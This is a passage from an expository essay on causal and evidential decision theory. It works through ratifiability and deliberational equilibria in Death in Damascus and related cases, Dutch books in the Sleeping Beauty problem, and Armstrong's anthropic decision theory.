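Going is better if x is below 0.45, and staying is better if it is above. Suppose the book is right 90% of the time and the traveller starts with x = 0.3. Going is worth 600 and staying 300, so CDT recommends Aleppo. But once he is sure that he will go, x rises to 0.9, which makes going worth 0 and staying worth 900. If he then becomes sure that he will stay, x falls to 0.1, which makes staying worth 100 and going worth 800. CDT recommends the other city whichever one he settles on. EDT avoids this because V(Damascus) is 100 and V(Aleppo) is 0 throughout. An evidentialist therefore stays in Damascus and avoids the ride, though he probably dies there.

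Now let the traveller use a chance device that sends him to Aleppo with probability p. Death knows p but cannot foresee how the device will come out, so he randomises too and goes to Aleppo with the same probability. If Death has responded to policy x and the traveller acts on policy y, the expected utility is

F(x, y) = 1,000[x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)] − 100y,

where the square bracket is the probability that the two of them are in different cities. A policy strictly between 0 and 1 is ratifiable only if both cities are equally good given that policy, since otherwise the traveller would do better to favour one of them. So 900 − 1,000p = 1,000p, which gives p = 0.45 and a value of 450. The ex ante value is F(p, p) = 1,900p − 2,000p². Its slope, 1,900 − 4,000p, is zero at p = 0.475, where the value is 451.25.

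| Probability of going, p | Causal value of Aleppo | Causal value of Damascus | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 0.475 | 425 | 475 | 451.25 |
| 1 | −100 | 1,000 | −100 |

The two answers differ because changing p also changes where Death goes, and only ex ante evaluation counts the resulting benefit. At p = 0.45 the two cities are equally good, so if p rises slightly, the change in the traveller's own movements doesn't affect how well he does. But Death now goes to Aleppo slightly more often, which helps the traveller because he is in Damascus more than half the time. A traveller who knew that his policy was 0.475 would see that staying was worth 50 more than going, so by CDT's standard he should stay.

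The calculations of the ratifiable policy and the ex ante optimum differ only in the order of two steps. To find the ratifiable policy, one differentiates F with respect to the traveller's probability alone and then sets the two probabilities equal. To find the ex ante optimum, one sets them equal before differentiating. *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*, a post about CDT's answer to this problem, took the steps in the wrong order and was later updated with a note saying so.

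### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey's version of ratifiability separates deciding on an act from performing it. The agent supposes she has made a final decision and uses EDT's formula to find which act would be best to perform, given that decision. Her decision is ratifiable if that act is the one she decided on.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time and foresees decisions but not last-minute slips. If the agent decides to take one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9, even if the agent then slips and takes both. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $901,000. If the agent decides to take both, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so an evidentialist who requires ratifiability agrees with the causalist.

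Arntzenius (2007) points out in *No Regrets* that the argument works only if deliberation can change the agent's credences in the outcomes conditional on her acts. It fails if the predictor also foresees slips, where the agent decides to take both boxes but takes only one. Taking one box would then still be a sign that the opaque box is full, and EDT would still favour taking one box. The causal version of ratifiability avoids this problem because it never conditions on the act.

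In Death in Damascus, neither city passes the causal test. A traveller who learns this knows that any firm decision will look like a mistake, but still does not know what to do.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Skyrms treated deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent does not jump to the act that looks best at the moment. Arntzenius adopts this account and describes it roughly as follows.

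1. The agent starts with a credence in each of his acts and in each state.
2. He works out the causal expected utility of each act. He also works out the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by his credences in the acts.
3. He raises his credence only in acts that are better than the status quo, without becoming certain of any of them.
4. He revises his credences in the states to match, usually by keeping fixed his credences conditional on each act.
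5. He repeats the process until it leaves his credences unchanged.

The add-and-rescale rule that moved a one-boxer towards two-boxing is of this kind. Suppose the traveller uses the rule and starts 80% confident that he will go to Aleppo, and so 80% confident that Death will be there.

| Round | Credence in going | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 100 | 800 |
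| 1 | 0.513 | 387 | 513 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 418 | 482 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 433 | 467 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 440 | 460 |

In the first round, the status quo is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 800 = 240. Staying beats it by 560, or 0.56 in thousands, so his credence in going falls to 0.8/1.56 = 0.513. It keeps falling towards 0.45, where neither city beats the status quo. A different rule might approach 0.45 faster, or overshoot it and come back, but it could not settle anywhere else. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous rule has a resting point if there are finitely many acts and states. Skyrms also considered games whose players start from the same credences, treat one another's acts as independent and know one another's rules. He showed that the resting points of their deliberations are exactly the game's Nash equilibria.

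Arntzenius thinks rationality requires being at the resting point. His starting principle, which he calls Piaf's maxim after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. A traveller who decides outright on either city violates the maxim, so a rational traveller ends his deliberation with a credence of 0.45 in going. Arntzenius calls this state a *mixed decision*, but he does not mean deciding by tossing a weighted coin. People seldom have a suitable device, and someone who did would face a different problem, with infinitely many acts. On his view, decision theory evaluates a person's credences in her acts and not the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. He also thinks that an ideally rational agent would be at the resting point all along, and that the gradual process only helps us see that there is one.

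Joyce's demand is weaker. Under his principle of full information, as *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* reports it, an agent should act on her assessment of utilities only if it reflects all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Her own growing inclination to go to Aleppo is such evidence, so she has to keep deliberating until she learns nothing new from it. At that point both cities have the same expected utility, and she may pick either. She will regret her choice as soon as she makes it, but Joyce does not think this makes it irrational.

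Arntzenius takes foreseeable regret to be a sign of irrationality, because one should defer to a future self who shares one's utilities and knows more, just as one would take advice from a better-informed friend. This is persuasive if the future self has learned something about the weather, but the traveller's future self has learned only that he will go to Aleppo. If the traveller takes that self's advice and stays, that will no longer be true. It seems doubtful that one has to defer to knowledge that one would destroy by acting on it. The objection does not apply to Joyce's weaker requirement, which is only that the agent use the evidence she has.

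How the traveller fares at the resting point depends on how Death makes his predictions. If Death knows only the traveller's probability of going and randomises to match it, a traveller whose probability is 0.45 survives 49.5% of the time. If Death infallibly foresees where the traveller ends up, the traveller always dies, and the best he can do is avoid the journey. His deliberation is the same in both cases because his credence that Death is in Aleppo equals his credence that he will go there. The 450 he calculates for each city is therefore no guide to how people in his position actually fare.

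Both versions face objections. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius and Wallace's approach depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues against Joyce that adding an intermediate step that should have no causal consequences to the problem makes his theory give the same answers as FDT, which, if correct, should trouble a causalist.

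### The psychopath button

Andy Egan (2007) gave a case in which many people feel sure that CDT is wrong. Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but not if he has to die, and he thinks only a psychopath would be likely to press it. In Arntzenius's version, pressing is worth 10 if Johnny is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0 conditional on not pressing.

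By CDT's formula, pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so Johnny should press. But once he is sure he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9 and the value of pressing falls to −89. Egan holds that he should not press, which is also EDT's verdict.

Johnny's starting credence that he is a psychopath already reflects how likely he thinks he is to press. If pressing is the only evidence of psychopathy, that credence is 0.9 times his credence that he will press. A credence of 0.01 therefore means that he is about 99% sure he won't press. The advice to press depends on his being almost certain that he won't follow it, which gives a causalist good reason to insist on further deliberation.

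Deliberation comes to rest when pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. That happens when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 10%. Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pressing is still worth 1. At the resting point, CDT no longer requires Johnny to press, but by Joyce's standard it still permits him to. Egan thought pressing would be a mistake.

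Arntzenius doesn't have strong intuitions about the case. He thinks a causalist could treat it like Newcomb's problem and say that Johnny should ignore what pressing would reveal about him, since pressing would not make him a psychopath. That reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer gains $1,000 whatever the predictor did, but whether Johnny gains by pressing the button depends on whether he is a psychopath.

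### Does a rational choice have to be a fixed point?

If nothing can make the traveller's choice unpredictable, he has no ratifiable act, but he will still be in some city tomorrow. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a theory that demands a ratifiable option gives no instruction here. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) says that ratificationist CDT "does not work well when randomisation is not possible". Arntzenius can reply that a deliberator always has credences about what he will do, even without a coin to toss, so he can always be in equilibrium.

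Schwarz changes the example to test this reply. Death is now right only 60% of the time, but Death's sister is also watching, and she will kill the traveller at once if he ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. With the earlier utilities, a firm decision to stay is worth 400 and a firm decision to go is worth 300. Neither is ratifiable, since a traveller who is sure of staying values going at 500, and one who is sure of going values staying at 600. Schwarz suggests that he should still commit to one of the cities, because he would die if he remained undecided.

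Arntzenius replies that cases like this one require a jump, from no punishment for a traveller who is completely sure to certain death for one who is slightly unsure. He argues that the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, so no physical system could respond in this way, and without the jump Brouwer's theorem again guarantees an equilibrium.

Continuity guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't give the traveller a reason to be in it. Suppose the sister's probability of striking rises smoothly from 0 when he is sure to nearly 1 when he has any serious doubt. If p is his credence in going, his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.4 + 0.2p. If the sister spares him, the two cities are equally good when this equals 0.45, so the equilibrium is at p = 0.25. A traveller who is only 75% sure of staying has serious doubts, so the sister almost certainly kills him. If he had made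 up his mind to stay, he would have had a 40% chance of living.

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) avoids penalties. The traveller faces Death as usual, but for a small fee he can let a coin, which Death cannot predict, choose his city. Suppose that survival is worth 1000, travel is free, the coin costs 10, and Death predicts the traveller's own choices with 99% accuracy. Tossing the coin gives him an even chance of survival, worth 500 − 10 = 490. Choosing a city himself gives him a 1% chance, worth 10. It seems obvious that he should pay. But whatever his credences about Death, he must give at least one city a probability of ½ or more of being safe. Going to that city has a causal expected utility of at least 500, so CDT never recommends the coin.

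In a reply also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz objects that Ahmed's argument ignores the dynamics of deliberation. As a traveller becomes inclined to stay, he should also become more confident that Death is in Damascus, which makes going look better. So a causalist cannot rationally resolve to stay or, for the same reason, to go. The only equilibrium appears to be for him to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

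This shows that CDT advises the traveller neither to stay nor to go, but still advises him not to pay for the coin. That advice is sensible if his indecision is settled by something Death could not have foreseen, because he then gets the same even chance as the coin for free. But if Death can foresee it, as the 99% accuracy implies, he has refused an option worth 490 and will probably die. The coin is not ratifiable, because a traveller who was sure of tossing it would value each city at 500 and see no reason to pay. Anyone who thinks he should pay has to accept that a rational choice need not be a fixed point of the causal best-reply function.

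### Good and bad fixed points

In other problems every act is ratifiable. Suppose an agent may take the left box or the right one. A predictor she regards as infallible has put $10 in the left box if he expected her to take it, or $100 in the right box if he expected her to take that. The other box is empty. If q is her credence that he expected her to take the right box, the left one is worth 10(1 − q) and the right one 100q. If she is sure which box she will take, she values that box at its full prize, $10 or $100, and the other at nothing, so both choices are fixed points. There is a third fixed point at q = 1/11, where each box is worth about $9.09.

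Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden (2016) raise a problem for CDT using self-reinforcing decisions like this one, in which settling on an act makes it look better. An agent who starts with q below 1/11 will settle on the left box after deliberating and be content with her $10. It is strange that expecting to choose badly could make the bad choice rational, especially when only the choice itself supports the expectation.

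Arntzenius foresaw that the result might depend on where the agent starts and which rule she uses, and he added the condition that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium with at least as much utility as any other. In this example, that means taking the right box.

The condition gives the right answer but is hard to justify on causal grounds. An agent who is sure of choosing the left box expects that switching to the right one would gain nothing and lose $10. The right-hand equilibrium is better only because the predictor would have acted differently, which causalists say does not count in Newcomb's problem. So Arntzenius uses a causal standard to decide which options are eligible and something closer to ex ante evaluation to choose among them. A one-boxer will ask why the second standard should apply only to options that pass the first.

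### Stable access

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have a different account of when a causal argument should persuade an agent. In their case, the Frustrater, boxes A and B contain $100 between them and an envelope contains $40. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, she put all $100 in the other. If she expected him to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. The causal expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But people who take a box nearly always find it empty, and Spencer and Wells think one should take the envelope.

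They still favour two boxes in Newcomb's problem. On their view, the fact that an act would actually turn out best can guide an agent only if she has *stable access* to it, which means roughly that she can know it and would still know it after deciding on the act. A two-boxer has stable access because she knows that taking both boxes pays more, and she still knows this after deciding to take them. In the Frustrater case, an agent who came to believe that box A was better would lose her grounds for that belief by deciding to take it.

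Stable access is a kind of fixed-point condition, but it applies to the reason for a choice and does not require every rational choice to be a fixed point. Taking the envelope is not ratifiable, because an agent who was sure she would take it would expect to find $50 in either box. On this view it is nevertheless rational, because she could not knowingly choose a better option and still think it better.

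A causalist might explain the envelope's appeal by risk aversion, since it offers a sure $40 instead of a gamble on $100 or nothing. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* examines how risk aversion fits with the deliberation approach, which he credits to Arntzenius, Joyce and Brad Armendt. Risk aversion may explain taking the envelope when it contains $40, but if it contained only $5, the risk aversion would have to be extreme, and taking the envelope would still earn more than taking a box.

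### Selling boxes to a causalist

In Newcomb's problem, the causalist can say that the predictor gave her a poor opportunity and that she made the best of it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which the causalist could decline to buy and lose nothing, but chooses a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

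Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so his expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The causal expected value of buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. Once he has paid, he too believes that his box is probably empty.

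The seller can also guarantee that the causalist loses money. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causalist knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy, which matters because perhaps nobody can predict a true causalist that well. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she profits by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.02. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, even though people try to be unpredictable in that game.

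None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable unless he can randomise. If he has a coin whose result the seller can't predict, buying each box with probability ½ is ratifiable and earns him $0.50 on average. However, ordinary CDT never requires him to toss it. It only permits him to when the boxes seem equally good, and a causalist who breaks ties alphabetically remains predictable. A ratificationist has a better defence because he must randomise. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise. Then no option is ratifiable, because a buyer who was sure of randomising would rather not buy. This does not guarantee her a profit, since a buyer who fears that both boxes are empty may decide not to buy. If she can see him toss the coin, and empties the boxes when he does, tossing it causes him a loss, so he will choose a box without it and she will profit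 as before.

The causalist might also excuse the Monday payment by appealing to a principle discussed in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan. Meacham argues against the principle, and it would not help the causalist much anyway. A buyer who could commit himself on Monday would not pay to cancel the sale, because planning to buy nothing costs less. But he would still lose on average in the original sale, which involves only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that changing one's mind over time can be reasonable, as it is for a causalist in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has examined him, but no comparable event occurs between Monday and Tuesday.

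They suggest a more promising repair, in which the buyer has several probability distributions over the boxes and judges each option by its lowest expected payoff across them. Each box is probably empty on some distribution, so he declines both. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better on every distribution. He keeps the dominance argument but gives up maximising expected utility with a single set of credences. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, which seems fair for agents who are predictable and know it, but the sale does not refute two-boxing.

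### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance, from his 2014 book, adds a second decision to Newcomb's problem, in which the agent must bet either that the prediction was right or that it was wrong. A version with invented stakes shows why this is awkward for a causalist. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Betting that he was right wins $2,500 if he was and loses $7,500 if he wasn't. Betting that he was wrong wins $7,500 if he was and loses $2,500 if he wasn't.

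Suppose first that she chooses her boxes and her bet together. The table gives the causal value of each plan in dollars, leaving out the expected million, which is the same for every plan in a column.

| Plan | If she is sure of taking both boxes | If she is sure of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | −6,500 | 1,500 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | 6,500 | −1,500 |
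| Both boxes, bet that he was right | 2,500 | −5,500 |
| Both boxes, bet that he was wrong | −500 | 7,500 |

Whichever option she is sure she will take, one box or both, her best plan is to take the other and bet that the predictor was wrong. Like the traveller in Damascus, she always does best by defying the prediction but can never settle on doing so.

If the bet comes after the choice of boxes, she will be 90% confident that the predictor was right, and will bet accordingly. Knowing this in advance, she should take both boxes if her credence that the opaque box is full is below 0.55, and one box if it is above. Both choices are then ratifiable. The one-boxing equilibrium is worth $901,500 and the two-boxing equilibrium $102,500, so Arntzenius's rule of choosing the best equilibrium recommends one box. A causalist who finds two-boxing obvious will not want to change her mind because of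 a side bet of a few thousand dollars.

Neal thinks that ordinary statistics would be enough to stage the standard problem, but argues that the insurance variant would require a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts. He concedes that CDT may be unstable in that scenario, but holds that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. If he is right, a causalist can dismiss Newcomb insurance as a fantasy, but the sale of the two boxes is harder to dismiss because the seller only has to guess a little better than chance.

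## Sleeping Beauty: betting without knowing which awakening this is

The seller of the two boxes could exploit the buyer because she predicted his choice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, nobody predicts Beauty's choice, but she may face the same decision twice without knowing it, and a bookmaker may be able to exploit that.

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) sets out the standard version. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands Tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday awakening. The awakenings feel alike, and she knows all this beforehand. When she wakes, what should her credence in Heads be?

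### One third or one half

Elga argues for 1/3, the answer known as *thirding*:

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because she could not tell them apart. So her credences in Monday-and-Tails and Tuesday-and-Tails are equal.
2. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in Heads should be ½. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and she would then be judging a fair coin that is still to fall. So her credences in Monday-and-Heads and Monday-and-Tails are equal.
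3. These three possibilities are the only ones, so each has a credence of 1/3.

David Lewis (2001) argued for ½, the answer known as *halfing*:

1. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads is ½.
2. By the time she wakes, she has learned nothing that bears on the coin, because she always knew that she would wake at least once. Nor has she forgotten anything that bears on it, which Arntzenius pointed out the argument also requires.
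3. Her credence should not change without a change in her evidence.

Elga rejects the third premise. Beauty has learned nothing new about what the world is like, but the day is now relevant to her credence in Heads, as it was not on Sunday, because if it is Tuesday, the coin landed Tails. Lewis's position also has an odd consequence. His Beauty has a credence of ½ in Monday-and-Heads and ¼ in each of Monday-and-Tails and Tuesday-and-Tails, so if she learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. *Double halfers* avoid this by keeping the credence at ½, but they must give up the usual rule for updating on evidence.

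Counting cases doesn't settle the dispute. Over many repetitions, a third of the awakenings follow Heads, but the coin lands Heads in half of the experiments. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that thirding fits standard Bayesian principles after all. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, gives a new argument against Lewis's position. In the argument, Beauty's credence in Heads is ½ while she dreams and falls when she wakes.

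### A bet at every awakening

If one of these credences led Beauty into bad bets, that would be a reason to reject it. Suppose a bookmaker offers her a bet at every awakening that wins 11 on Tails and loses 20 on Heads. On Sunday, she can calculate that accepting every time has an expected value of ½ × 22 − ½ × 20 = +1.

When she wakes, whether she should accept depends on her credence in Heads and on whether she counts her choice on the other awakening along with this one. If she follows CDT, she doesn't count it, because she cannot affect what she does on another day, so she values a single bet that wins 11 on Tails. If she follows EDT, accepting now is evidence that she accepts on both days, so she expects to win 22 on Tails. The table also shows what happens if the bookmaker cuts the prize from 11 to 6.

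| How Beauty evaluates accepting | Tails wins 11 | Tails wins 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, on Sunday | +1 | −4 |
| CDT with thirding | ⅔ × 11 − ⅓ × 20 = +0.67 | −2.67 |
| CDT with halfing | ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.50 | −7 |
| EDT with halfing | ½ × 22 − ½ × 20 = +1 | −4 |
| EDT with thirding | ⅔ × 22 − ⅓ × 20 = +8 | +1.33 |

A bet that loses 20 on Heads is worth taking only if it wins more than 10 at each Tails awakening. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both use this threshold. The causal halfer doesn't count the second awakening at all and requires more than 20, so she turns down a prize of 11 even though the bet is worth taking. The evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in the payoff. She accepts anything above 5, including a prize of 6, which loses 4 on average. If Beauty accepts the bet at 11 and refuses it at 6, an observer can't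 tell from those choices whether her credence in Heads is 1/3 or 1/2.

### The Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty an even-money bet of 15 on Tails. At each awakening, he offers her an even-money bet of 10 on Heads. A halfer thinks all of these bets are fair, and a tiny bonus would make her accept them. If the coin lands Heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands Tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way she loses 5 overall. A thirder avoids this sure loss because she refuses the waking bets.

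Hitchcock's halfer follows CDT. Arntzenius had noted in 2002 that a halfer who follows EDT would calculate differently, and Draper and Pust used this point against Hitchcock. An evidential halfer expects to lose 20 on Tails, so she values the waking bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refuses it. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, therefore built another Dutch book, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the second bet. Lewis's halfer is then 2/3 confident of Heads and would risk 20 to win 10. Together with Hitchcock's Sunday bet, this again loses her 5 whether the coin lands Heads or Tails. Following EDT doesn't help her, because she knows that she gets the offer only at this awakening. Double halfers avoid the loss because their credence in Heads is still ½ after they learn that it is Monday.

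Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, stresses that a proper Dutch book must work on someone who knows when the bookmaker will offer each bet. Joseph Halpern's supposed Dutch book against thirders fails this test. It combines an even-money Sunday bet of 15 on Heads with a waking bet that wins 10 on Tails and loses 20 on Heads. If the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, Beauty can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she refuses. If he offers it on Tuesday too, she gains 5 overall if the coin lands Tails.

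Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, because only these combinations avoid Dutch books. The worked bets suggest why. Beauty will accept waking bets with a negative ex ante value only if she counts the second awakening twice or not at all, and the bookmaker can then use a fair Sunday bet to spread the loss evenly over Heads and Tails. For example, the bet that wins 6 has an ex ante value of −4. If the evidential thirder also takes an even-money bet of 16 on Heads on Sunday, she is certain to lose 4. Her mistake is accepting a waking bet that loses on average, and the Dutch book makes that loss certain.

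### White, black and grey rooms

In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) noticed that Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. He describes a variant in which she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, but in rooms of different colours. One fair coin determines whether the Monday room is white or black. A second coin determines whether the Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Beauty can see the colour of her room but does not know the day.

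The bookmaker offers two kinds of bet:

- Before the experiment, he offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands Grey. It wins 22 or loses 20, so its expected value is +1 and Beauty accepts.
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed Opposite. It wins 9 or loses 24.

If the coin lands Grey, she makes the second bet once and ends with 22 − 24 = −2. If it lands Opposite, she makes it twice and ends with −20 + 9 + 9 = −2.

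Suppose she wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room on Tuesday, Monday with a black room on Tuesday, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Halfers and thirders should agree that each case has a probability of 1/3, because every possible course of the experiment has two awakenings, and in each of these three cases exactly one is in a white room. Her credence in Opposite is therefore 2/3. If she follows CDT, accepting is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, so she refuses. If she follows EDT, she reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, so accepting is worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4. She accepts in both rooms and loses 2 for certain.

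EDT recommends the wrong choice because it relies on a biased sample of black rooms. Her choice is evidence about what she does in black rooms, but seeing a white room rules out the only case in which accepting in a black room would lose money, a black room on Monday followed by a grey one.

The argument assumes that a choice in a white room is evidence about choices in black rooms, and an evidentialist could deny this. Conitzer replies that it would be strange to see someone treat a person on her left kindly and draw no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. He also needs only one case in which the link holds, so he can stipulate that a brain scan has shown Beauty that colour doesn't influence her decisions. The link need not be strong. The gain from accepting is 6d − 2, where d is how much accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other, so the Dutch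 book works whenever d is above 1/3.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know more than she does. He could sleep and wake alongside her and lose his memory as she does, and she would still accept his bets even if he had explained his whole strategy on Sunday. A halfer who follows EDT could avoid the loss by ignoring the colour, since her credence in Opposite would then be ½ and the waking bet would be worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. But EDT in its usual form does not allow her to disregard evidence she has.

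The loss also arises without amnesia. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one waking only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. They too accept every bet and lose 2. He grants that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality, since rational prisoners can do badly together in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though the prisoners want different things and the twins do not. He also grants that the argument does not seem to apply when an act is evidence about a lesion or a prediction, so an evidentialist might keep EDT for those cases. That would be awkward, because EDT treats all evidence about the world alike, and the evidentialist would need a reason to make an exception for evidence about one's own other choices.

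CDT may be vulnerable to Dutch books too. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) claims to complete the case against CDT by giving a book against causal thirders in a generalised version of the problem. It attributes the loss to CDT, which lets outcomes that the agent knows are impossible affect her decision. It also combines this book with Briggs's book against evidential thirders to argue for halfing. But Conitzer's book works against evidential halfers too, so if all these arguments succeed, every combination of decision theory (CDT or EDT) and credence (half or a third) loses money in some variant, and immunity to Dutch books can't tell us which credence is right.

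An example in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives a further reason not to infer credences from winnings. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she follows CDT and is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other, pressing Right now earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whether those choices are both Left or both Right. So she always presses Right and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

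Nobody disputes the credences in this game, because it has no coin. Conitzer then adds a coin that lands Heads 99% of the time. Heads leaves the game unchanged, and Tails pays $100 for each press of Left. A causal Beauty with the right credence still presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly swapped the probabilities of Heads and Tails, she would press Left and average $201. This problem does not arise when the payoffs from different awakenings add up, as they do in most betting arguments. In those games, a causal thirder always gets the highest ex ante value.

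A causalist could also deny that such losses show any irrationality. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a game in which partners always share the same decision theory, and causalists do worse than evidentialists. It argues that this is Newcomb's problem again, because a causalist paired with another causalist could only have done worse by choosing differently.

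### Choosing linked decisions without a credence

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. He leaves Beauty's credence on waking unsettled and uses only the coin's ordinary probability of ½, her values, and the fact that her choices on the two days must match.

Suppose that at each awakening she can buy, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 on Tails. If she cares about her total winnings, then on Sunday she values a policy of buying at

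½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she wants to buy at any price below £2/3. If she treats her two waking selves as separate people and cares about their average winnings, the value is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and she wants to buy only below £½. She therefore bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second. An averaging Beauty would also refuse the bet that wins 11 and loses 20, since it is worth −4.5 to her even on Sunday. The ex ante value of +1 took it for granted that she wanted as much money as possible in total.

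Armstrong gets from the Sunday plan to the choice on waking by assuming that an agent can commit her future selves to a plan if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. For copies with no past self to make the plan, he adds that how a problem came about should not matter if the choices, probabilities and consequences are the same.

Selfish copies need a further principle, that agents should make the same choice in any two problems that offer the same linked decisions with the same utilities. Even then, the most they will pay depends on what selfishness means. Suppose Heads creates either Beauty or an identical copy called Snow White, and Tails creates both. If Beauty puts no value on what happens to Snow White, her expected value from buying at price x is −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, so she will pay at most £2/3. If she counts whoever exists after Heads as herself, she will pay at most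 £½.

For agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. Two identical agents, for example, choose alike even if they both believe that they will choose differently, so only the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming. An agent who follows *anthropic decision theory* accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking.

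A self-confirming linking is thus a fixed point, like a self-consistent belief, and raises the same problem of choosing among several. Armstrong notes that CDT can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, in which each agent expects the other to decide as if their choices were independent. In the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma, he favours the belief that the twins will choose alike, because it makes both better off, and anyone planning for them in advance would agree. He does not claim to have found the ideal decision theory, and he admits that agents who differ would also need to agree on how to divide their gains.

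### Sleeping Kelly

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to the whole betting literature on the ground that Beauty should not maximise expected money. Suppose she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on Tails at even odds each time she wakes. To maximise her expected wealth, she would stake everything every time, and the first Heads would ruin her. If she repeats the experiment many times and carries her wealth forward, she should maximise its long-run growth rate, as the Kelly criterion for gamblers prescribes. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b and Tails by (1 + b)², so the average growth per experiment, in logarithms, is

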